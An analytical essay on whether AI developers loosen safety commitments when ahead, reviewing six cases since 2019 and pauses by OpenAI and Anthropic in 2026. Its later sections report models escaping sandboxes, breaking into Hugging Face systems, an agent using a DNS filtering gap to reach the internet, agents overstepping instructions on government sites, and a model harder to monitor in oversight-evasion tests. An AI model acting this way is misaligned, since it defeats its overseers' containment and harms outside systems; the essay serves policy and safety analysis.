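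OpenAI's figures also affect Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in the lead. After its November announcement, Anthropic could hardly deny that it had, or would soon have, a highly capable model. The promise also depended on clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, which is much harder to argue now that OpenAI has published its loss curve. OpenAI published the curve to help slow the race, but may have weakened one of the few written promises that could have required Anthropic to slow down.

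## Promises of restraint that developers later loosened

A developer can rewrite its own safety policy, so a written promise restrains it only while it chooses to keep the promise. Some critics expect companies to lose interest in restraint once they take the lead, because a promise to be careful requires them to give up little until then. If the critics are right, the loosening should come soon after a developer takes the lead. Six cases since 2019 offer a rough test of this prediction.

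### OpenAI and GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and declined to release it. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which Dario Amodei co-wrote while at OpenAI, cites "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", including fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI was ahead of the field at the time, and GPT-2 set records on a range of language tests without any training specific to them. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it cut perplexity from the previous best of 99 to 8.6.

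OpenAI promised very little. It called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment, conceded that other researchers could reproduce the model, and said it would discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted "staged release", publishing larger and larger versions over time. It released a version with 345 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, explains that the gaps between releases left time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

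Meanwhile, others were catching up. Several researchers reproduced all or part of GPT-2 in 2019, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and one announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI. By November, Google had released T5, a model with up to 11 billion parameters.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate how credible the models' text was, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI acknowledged that larger models had appeared since August, and said it had kept to its plan to give the field a complete test of staged release. So it withheld the model while it was ahead and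 released it after others had built bigger ones, the opposite of what the critics would predict.

In August 2019 OpenAI wrote that staged release, combined with sharing models with partners, would probably be "a key foundation of responsible publication in AI". It later described its next model, GPT-3, as much more capable than any previous language model on every benchmark. In June 2020 it began selling access to GPT-3 through an API instead, which lets other companies' software use a model while the developer keeps the model itself. The first of OpenAI's three stated reasons was that the income would help pay for its research. It also argued, VentureBeat reported, that an API was "inherently safer" because a company can cut off harmful users but can't recall a model it has published. Selling access restricted the model more tightly than staged release had, but outsiders can learn little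 about a company's willingness to make sacrifices from a restriction that earns it money.

OpenAI later shortened its safety testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to examine a new model, o3, whereas GPT-4 had undergone six months of testing before its release in 2023. People involved said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a tester who thought the company should have been growing more cautious. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, and it had never promised to spend six months on every model.

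By then OpenAI no longer had a clear lead. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was first on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' choices between answers from two anonymous models. OpenAI added its clause on less careful rivals to its safety policy that month.

### Anthropic and the frontier

Anthropic's early restraint applied to frontier models, the most capable at a given time. The company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and won much of the market that Anthropic might have had.

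Anthropic began releasing Claude in March 2023. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay from the same month, it wrote that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities and would be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier abilities. It said it was now willing to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

In private, staff seem to have gone further. Mowshowitz gathers several recollections in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Ruben Bloom, a critic, says employees told him in 2022, when explaining why they worked at Anthropic, that "Anthropic commits to not push the frontier". Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly had a similar understanding from Amodei. But in a 2023 fundraising document obtained by TechCrunch, Anthropic told other investors that it planned a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available.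 It predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

On 4 March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3. OpenAI's GPT-4 had led for a year, but Anthropic reported that the largest version of Claude 3 beat it on most common benchmarks. Later that month, that version also narrowly overtook GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena. Anthropic argued in its announcement that being at the frontier was the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes for society.

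People still dispute whether Anthropic broke a promise. Mowshowitz had believed that the company would stay behind the frontier. He concedes that Anthropic may never strictly have promised this, but argues that it must have known people were making major life decisions because they believed it, and did nothing to correct them. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, thinks staff did make such promises but admits that most of the evidence is private. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, grants that talk of not pushing the frontier helped the company recruit people who worried about safety.

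No public document contains the promise as Bloom remembers it. *Core Views* expresses a wish, and Anthropic could fairly say that narrowly beating a year-old model didn't advance the frontier by much. But its later models clearly did. People who had relied on a private assurance had no text to cite.

The case doesn't fit the critics' theory well either, because Anthropic gave up its restraint while it was still behind and took the lead as a result.

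### Changes just before a safety level took effect

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when GPT-4 was the best public model. The policy grouped precautions into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model that could help people make biological weapons, for example, would need ASL-3 protection against misuse and theft.

Anthropic also promised to define its tests for each level before its models reached the level below. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, cited this promise when defending the policy against someone who doubted it would ever force a pause. Anthropic dropped the commitment on 31 March 2025, according to its changelog, saying that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups and that the rule added needless complexity.

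On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. Until then the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated" insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered. The new version excluded every insider working for a state and all other sophisticated insiders. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3.

Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of the two dangers the standard covered. A catastrophe with biological weapons would probably require many people to have unguarded access to a model, and they are more likely to get it through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats the model's safeguards, than through theft. With automated research, the main danger at this level was that a model would sabotage work inside the company, which doesn't require anyone to steal it. A single insider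 who stole a model and published it would give everyone unguarded access, which weakens the argument about weapons. Anthropic answers that too few employees could manage such a theft to affect the overall risk significantly.

These reasons would have been equally good a year earlier. But a company may not examine a requirement closely until it has to comply, and may only then discover that part of it makes little sense or that the company can't comply in time. Either discovery would lead to a change in the final two weeks, so the timing is not evidence of which one Anthropic made. Anthropic had not just taken the lead, since Gemini 2.5 Pro still led Chatbot Arena.

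### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to stop building more capable models, or to hold back their release, if it became able to build them before it could meet the safety requirements. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI, trace how the exceptions to this promise grew.

At first Anthropic allowed itself an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. In October 2024 it added a much broader exception, under which it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

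Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise and added the narrower ones about rivals that are still in the policy's appendix. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic previously started with demanding safeguards for future models and could relax them if rivals didn't match them. It now starts with less demanding safeguards and adopts stronger ones if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, because the old policy required it to wait in that case and the new one lets it proceed.

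Anthropic also removed a lower threshold for automated research. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached this threshold. Most of the automated tests were too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, so the company relied partly on a survey of its own staff.

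Anthropic offered more openness in place of the pause. It began publishing its Risk Reports, which also cover some models it uses only internally. It introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals such as keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour. The company grades its own progress and describes the goals as "not hard commitments". Anthropic did not weaken any precaution already in place.

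### The collective action argument

A collective action problem arises when everyone in a group would be better off if all of them acted, but no member gains by acting alone. Anthropic argued that pausing development is such a problem, because a developer that stopped alone would leave the least careful companies to set the pace and lose its own ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

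Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He thought unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and denied that the company had made a U-turn.

Anthropic (2026) also described what had gone wrong with the original plan. It had expected its thresholds to produce clear evidence of danger that would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. For example, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. By the time it had run longer laboratory studies, more powerful models were available. Governments had meanwhile become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some precautions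 also looked impossible for one company to achieve. RAND judged that the highest level on its security scale, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund report another of Anthropic's arguments for the change. Under the old policy, the company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive precautions or even a pause. Removing the pause makes it easier to report a crossing honestly. In November 2026 Anthropic did announce that it had met its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, and it might have hesitated longer if the announcement had obliged it to stop. But without that obligation, the announcement also provides less protection.

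Whether one developer's pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe depends on how the dangers from different developers combine. Suppose a careful developer's AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless developer's AI has a 10% chance. If only the first such AI matters, and the careful developer would otherwise build it, pausing raises the risk from 5% to 10%. But if each AI poses an independent risk, the total risk when both developers go ahead is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9, or 14.5%, and the careful developer's pause lowers it to 10%.

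Anthropic's argument works best when the first company determines everything that follows. That seems less true of the danger that an AI escapes human control, since a second uncontrolled AI would add to the risk. Even then, staying in the race could be safer if it made a careless rival more careful. If Anthropic's research and example cut the rival's risk from 10% to 5%, the total risk would be 9.75%, slightly less than the 10% if Anthropic had paused. So the argument depends on the Race to the Top, and on how much influence Anthropic really has over its competitors.

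### Tied to the mast

A member of Anthropic's board explained its new policy by contrasting the policy's flexibility with tying the company "to the mast", Semafor reports. The phrase alludes to the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus orders his crew to tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

Habryka says that Anthropic employees had earlier used the same image to recommend the old policy, telling him on more than a dozen occasions that it bound the company to the mast. When he asked them about the frontier, they assured him that he should hold the company to this policy, not to any vaguer promise. Some also told him that Anthropic aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it couldn't.

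Hubinger's defence of the policy, which Mowshowitz reprints, gave the same impression. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. He also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 the market probability was about zero.

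Hubinger now says he meant that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic could never move them. The text did allow for revisions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had long been more guarded about such commitments, and Habryka accepts that Karnofsky has been consistent. Thomas thinks people have taken Hubinger's comment out of context, but concedes that much of the original text, and many statements by employees in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments look far more ironclad than they proved to be. He calls this poor judgement and includes himself among those responsible.

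If senior researchers believed the policy could force a pause, Anthropic misled its own staff as well as outsiders, perhaps unintentionally. If they didn't, they let others go on believing it. Either way, the company benefited, because the promise made it easier for people worried about AI to work there and for its critics to relax.

### Was Anthropic right to withdraw the promise?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at Cambridge, objected to the change. People want commitments, he wrote, so that they can rely on them when circumstances are unfavourable. A promise to stop means little if it holds only while stopping is easy. He added that Anthropic had used its promise to dismiss critics, recruit staff and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas disputes the last charge, saying the company wanted to show that such commitments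 worked so that legislators would adopt them.

Competition can't have surprised Anthropic, which in 2023 trailed OpenAI and was already competing with Google, yet still chose an exception limited to extreme emergencies. The politics did change. Anthropic had hoped that by the time its models reached the higher levels, the world would see the danger and governments would help impose safeguards that no company could achieve alone. A reasonable person could revise a plan because of that change, but a promise to hold back alone matters most when governments are doing nothing.

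Few of the critics wanted Anthropic to keep the promise for its own sake. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and agrees that the company should have abandoned it, but thinks people who break promises should be held accountable. Mowshowitz would rather the company retreat openly than change the policy quietly just before a release. He concludes that the company now has only intentions, and that outsiders must decide how much to trust its leaders to act on them.

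Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3.0 and then warmed to it. They considered three courses open to Anthropic:

- It could keep the promise and actually pause, falling behind its rivals.
- It could keep the promise and use the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding.
- It could withdraw the promise openly and offer something else in its place.

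They prefer the last, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow. They hold this view partly because they think Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. Someone who thought the promise had a fair chance of working would see a greater loss.

They also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and may give other companies an excuse to weaken their policies without becoming more open. They say the new reports depend mostly on the company "grading its own homework", and that Anthropic could have made some firm promises that were easy to keep, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it deploys its most capable models. They argue that if the problem is one of collective action, the company ought to campaign much harder for regulation.

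Chris Painter of METR welcomed the emphasis on openness but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports his comments and discusses the change alongside the Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic over military uses of its models.

The dates make it unlikely that the Pentagon caused the change. Thomas says that employees were discussing something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025 and could read similar drafts for at least three months before its release. The dates also make it less likely that Anthropic withdrew its promise because it had taken the lead. Mowshowitz considered the company arguably in front by spring 2026, but in January 2025 OpenAI was ahead, having just announced o3. The board approved the final text only shortly before its release, so Anthropic's competitive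 position may still have affected that decision.

Anthropic wrote a "frontier compliance framework", separate from its main policy and weaker, to satisfy legal requirements. According to Mowshowitz, Calvin objected that the framework contains no binding provisions on the models Anthropic uses internally. Amodei told him that the new policy was necessary for flexibility and gave the same reason for the framework. Keeping the two documents separate also makes the main policy easier to revise.

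### Google's caution over chatbots

Google relaxed its restraint after falling behind. In May 2021 it demonstrated LaMDA, a chatbot that could converse fluently on almost any subject, but did not release it to the public. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, two of the researchers behind the project, left that year. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Google's refusal to release LaMDA had frustrated them.

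OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two weeks later, according to CNBC, a Google employee asked at a staff meeting whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, replied that wrong answers could damage a large company's reputation more than a start-up's, so a large company had to move more conservatively. But in January 2023 the New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google announced its chatbot Bard in February and opened it to the public in March.

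In April, Bloomberg reported that employees who tested Bard before its launch found its advice dangerous, and that one begged the company not to release it. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority. Its earlier caution had been partly commercial, since a chatbot that made mistakes could have hurt the reputation of its profitable search engine, and Google had never promised to keep LaMDA private. Still, Google had the technology for well over a year before releasing it, and did so within four months of losing the public lead.

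### What the dates favour

Of the three explanations, gaining the lead fits these cases least well. Only Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause promise came when the company was arguably ahead, and it had started considering the change when it was behind. Anthropic had already given up its earlier restraint by the time Claude 3 put it ahead.

Losing the lead could explain Google's release of Bard and OpenAI's shorter testing. It could also partly explain the release of GPT-2, though OpenAI might have released the model on about the same schedule without competition.

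The best explanation for Anthropic's changes to its written policy is that its models were nearing the policy's thresholds. Less than two months before it first applied ASL-3, it dropped its commitment to define the next level's tests, and eight days before, it narrowed the security standard. It withdrew its promise to pause when its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the highest thresholds within two years, and it said openly that it wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". The promises required little of Anthropic while dangerous models were far off. As those models got closer, Anthropic had better information about the promises and a stronger motive to escape them.

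However, the company in front usually reaches a threshold first, so it is hard to separate the effect of leading from the effect of nearing a threshold. No one can tell whether a company without written thresholds, like Google in early 2023, is approaching one. The selection of cases is also a problem because it leaves out promises that developers kept, such as OpenAI's precautions for its first model at the Critical level in 2026.

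Six cases would prove little even if chosen at random. Suppose three companies each lead a third of the time and loosen their promises without regard to who is ahead. On average, two of the six changes would come from the company in the lead, and four or more would do so about 10% of the time. The actual number is one, or two if Claude 3 counts. That gives no sign that leading makes developers loosen their promises, but a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed in so few cases. Three of the cases also come from one company, so they are weaker evidence than three independent ones.

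| Case | Original restraint | What changed | Stated reason | Leader by public measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-2 | Withheld the full model for fear of misuse (February 2019) | Released it in stages, ending in November 2019 | No strong evidence of misuse, and a wish to test staged release | OpenAI at first, but others had larger models by November |
| Google: chatbots | Kept LaMDA from the public (from May 2021) | Released Bard (March 2023) | Internal plan to accept more risk | OpenAI |
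| Anthropic: the frontier | Did not wish to speed up AI progress (March 2023); stronger assurances in private | Released Claude 3 (March 2024) | Being at the frontier helps to steer AI | OpenAI until the release, then narrowly Anthropic |
| OpenAI: safety testing | Six months for GPT-4 (2023), though never promised for later models | Days for o3 (April 2025) | More efficient tests, according to OpenAI; competition, according to insiders | Google |
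| Anthropic: security | ASL-3 to cover all but the most sophisticated state-backed insiders | Excluded all sophisticated or state-backed insiders (May 2025) | Theft by insiders adds little to the risk | Google |
| Anthropic: pausing | Promised to pause if safeguards fell behind (September 2023) | Withdrew the general promise (February 2026) | A lone pause could leave the least careful in front | Arguably Anthropic |

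## Pauses and delays by leading developers in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused or delayed work several times in 2026, which the six cases of loosened promises don't include. Neither company gave the size of its lead as the reason. They acted because models had escaped from test environments or become too good at hacking, or because the next model needed better protection.

| Period | What the developer held back | Stated reason | Length |
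|---|---|---|---|
| April to June | Anthropic: general release of its Mythos models | Skill at hacking | About two months |
| July and August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models | Models had broken into another company's systems | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| August and September | OpenAI: some work on GPT-6 Astra, and its release | Possible "Critical" ability in cybersecurity | Just under four weeks |
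| September | OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | An agent had reached the internet | At most 11 days, until 1 October |
| From November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | A higher standard of security and alignment | At least six weeks |
| Announced in November | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Filters against misuse were too weak | No fixed end |

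### The Mythos models

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because it judged the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It first gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their own software. On 9 June, according to The Next Web, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with guardrails that block high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Three days later the US government forced the company to withdraw its most advanced models for a few weeks.

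Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from most customers for two months and gave up those sales. The delay helped keep a hacking tool away from criminals, but it did not reduce Anthropic's lead. The company's researchers could use the model during that time, and by their own estimate it made them about four times as productive. Most rivals could not study it. If the danger is that one company has a much better research assistant than everyone else, delaying the release slightly increases that danger.

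### OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face incident

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and broken into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever the models could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume.

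On 18 August OpenAI said it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller runs continued, partly to gather evidence about how the models behaved. In a separate notice, OpenAI stressed that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

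There was also a narrower pause that summer. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff had been trying out a model trained to work on long tasks, and it failed in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to design new tests.

OpenAI writes that its new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but doesn't give a total. It says monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Monitoring continues after training resumes, so its cost could eventually exceed that of the pause.

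OpenAI also had something to gain from a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several recent departures, including the company's head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. Keeping researchers is one of the private gains that can make a delay worthwhile for a company. Freedman still considered the effort legitimate, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said openly that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

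The pause came days after Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (2026), reports that Anthropic had also had incidents. After reviewing more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, it disclosed three in which its models had reached real systems outside the test. It froze the configuration of some reinforcement learning environments and paused nonessential training. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, Fortune (2026) reports, but the transfers began in April, before the review.

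Anthropic and OpenAI had similar problems but came to different public conclusions about whether to pause. The difference may be partly justified, because OpenAI's models had broken out of their test environments, whereas Anthropic's test environments had mistakenly had internet access. But each company decided for itself how serious its incidents were.

### What the Critical finding stopped

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity for a forthcoming model, later released as GPT-6 Astra. The model had not been involved in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways to reach the Critical threshold. A model could find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or it could devise and carry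 out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

OpenAI publicly raised the alarm the day after it reached this conclusion. It paused all work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, but some training and evaluation already met them and went ahead. Eleven days later, many jobs were still paused, and OpenAI was moving safety research to the secure systems first.

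Further tests confirmed the suspicion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In another exercise, it built an attack that took control of a computer when someone opened a web file in a browser.

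OpenAI published this finding on 1 September, judged the safeguards sufficient for release in the same post, and released Astra two days later. It made the formal finding only once it considered the safeguards ready, so the halt that its policy requires at the Critical level never had to begin. OpenAI deserves credit for taking precautions when it only suspected the danger, but the case also shows that a company can time a formal finding so that the promised halt is already unnecessary.

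The evidence for the safeguards was mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests in a set of tests designed to get round its restrictions, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has further filters for harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. OpenAI called this decline serious, and it makes Astra's good behaviour in tests less reassuring because testers can see less of the model's reasoning.

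In response to the alarm, OpenAI delayed Astra by a few weeks, improved the security around it and limited its strongest hacking functions to a small group of trusted testers. It also briefly paused the large reinforcement learning run for future versions, which it restarted on 28 August.

### The halt in September

The next incident came on 20 September, 17 days after Astra's release. An agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web without access to the real one. It tried to reach a search engine directly and failed. It then found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses, and used the gap to contact a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a human reviewer received it three minutes later.

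OpenAI stopped the run in which the agent escaped and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case (the written argument that the work was safe) had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring had worked, but the model could reach the internet. OpenAI resumed the paused work on 1 October, but it had decided never to restart the run it had stopped. That run already penalised such escapes, so OpenAI planned a new one with more alignment training.

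This pause is the clearest example in 2026 of a company stopping because its own written argument had failed. It was also broader than the August pause, although ChatGPT and the service for other companies' software ran as usual. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again.

Public pressure may have contributed to the halt. OpenAI announced it on 25 September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while gathering information from federal government websites. In one case, they found public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Transluce, an outside evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department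 of Education site. OpenAI did not confirm this.

OpenAI's reasons for stopping had nothing to do with the size of its lead. An agent escaping onto the internet would be a problem for a company in any position, and a large lead with perfect containment would have given OpenAI no reason to stop. President Trump, asked about AI that week, said the United States was far ahead of China and would stay there, so it would not be "putting on brakes."

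### Anthropic's measures in November

Anthropic's delay was different because no incident prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints a passage from Amodei's November essay. In it, Amodei writes that Anthropic decided its next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time, so it moved the start of pretraining from November to January. It wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. If progress is unsatisfactory in January, Anthropic may wait longer.

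Amodei announced in the same essay that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models because the filters that detect misuse were not good enough for more capable ones. It had limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes both passages.

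Nolan reports that Anthropic had also reassigned dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The company was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These transfers could be a larger sacrifice than the delay because, unlike the delay, they don't end in January.

Amodei mentioned that the race was close, adding that American companies rarely lead Chinese ones by more than a year, but only to show how much Anthropic was giving up. He didn't suggest that Anthropic's own lead had become too large, even though the company had announced 20 days earlier that it had met its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

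One measure does address how fast a lead can grow. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei compares such a wait to a control rod slowing the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The company could still sell the model or test its safety during the wait, but it would not immediately use the model to help build the next one. The limit on internal use may have had a similar effect for a time, although Anthropic gave a different reason for it.

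### How much time the delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The figure comes from the group's computer model of how AI speeds up AI research. Lifland suspects the estimate is slightly too low.

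The result is so small because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep designing algorithms and running experiments, and the model that starts training in January will benefit from their work. The company loses only the extra help that the new model would have given during the weeks it is delayed.

A simple calculation, much cruder than the group's own model, shows how six weeks can shrink to a few days. Suppose research proceeds at speed *v*₀ with the current model and would proceed at speed *v*₁ with the next one. If the next model arrives *D* days late, the company falls behind by *D*(*v*₁ − *v*₀). At the new speed, it needs this many days to catch up:

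*D*(1 − *v*₀/*v*₁)

For a delay of 42 days, the results are:

| How much the next model speeds up research | Time lost |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2 days |
| 8% | 3 days |
| 50% | 14 days |
| 100% | 21 days |

The estimated loss of two to three days assumes that the next model would speed up research by 5% to 8%. If the speedup were much larger, the delay would set research back further, but never by more than the full six weeks. The estimate also assumes that the company can make good use of its researchers and computers while it waits. If many of the researchers' ideas can only be tested in a full-sized training run, the loss would be greater.

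The 14-day wait is shorter, but it would apply to every new frontier model. Lifland estimates that, if Anthropic kept it in place while AI took over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The delays add up, and each is longer when the new model is a bigger improvement on the last. For example, if six models in a row each made research 50% faster, each 14-day wait would set research back by 4.7 days, for a total of 28 days.

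In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. This second calculation is not an independent check, since it depends on the same assumptions as the first. They compare their results with Amodei's hope, in his September essay, that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two", whereas the 60-day wait he wants the law to impose would delay superintelligence by about four months.

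Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", and he and Lifland could both be right because they judge the delay by different standards. Amodei compares it with the lead one company has over another. If a rival is three months behind, six weeks is nearly half of that lead, and customers who want the best model may go elsewhere. Lifland is asking when somebody will build dangerous AI, and a delay could cost Anthropic billions of dollars in sales but barely change that date.

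If its rivals kept working, Anthropic's lead in releasing new models would shrink by six weeks, but its lead in research might shrink by only a few days. The research lead matters more here because research speed is what makes a lead destabilizing.

The estimate has weaknesses. Lifland says the group's results for the waiting periods are medians of wide distributions, and the model has to assume how much each new AI will contribute to research, which nobody can yet measure well. The group also wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, so it has its own reason to find smaller steps inadequate. But Lifland calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, which suggests that the group did not set out to belittle the measures.

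### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could easily see when OpenAI and Anthropic released their models, but they had to rely on the companies' own statements for almost everything else. Government agencies confirmed parts of OpenAI's account of the incidents on their websites but could not confirm that the company had stopped training.

A delay in pretraining is especially hard to verify because it requires evidence that something did not happen. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, a reader called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and called the next weeks a pause, when it would have spent them on reinforcement learning anyway. Nothing Anthropic has published rules this out. Another reader, Jacob Young, replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a deception on this scale. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic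 might also notice it.

On 4 December Kaplan published a chart of Anthropic's pretraining loss over time. Later versions may show a gap around the end of 2026, but the gap would look the same whether the company was being careful or wasn't ready.

The 14-day wait would be easier to check. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer send an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from a model's exact weights, before using that version internally for anything but safety testing. The hash would show that those weights existed on that date without revealing anything useful about the model. The auditor would still need some way to know which model the researchers were using, and someone would have to decide how much more capable a new version must be to require a new wait. annawang suggests penalties for a developer that wrongly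 claims an exemption.

### Costly signals or affordable delays

There is evidence that the companies were sincere, since both did much more than they needed to for good publicity. OpenAI abandoned a training run, accepted a permanent increase in its computing costs and twice publicly admitted that its controls had failed. Anthropic delayed its next model although no incident had forced it to, which may have cost it more than $2 billion in revenue. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, points out that the delay was only one of several costly steps, along with moving researchers from capabilities to safety.

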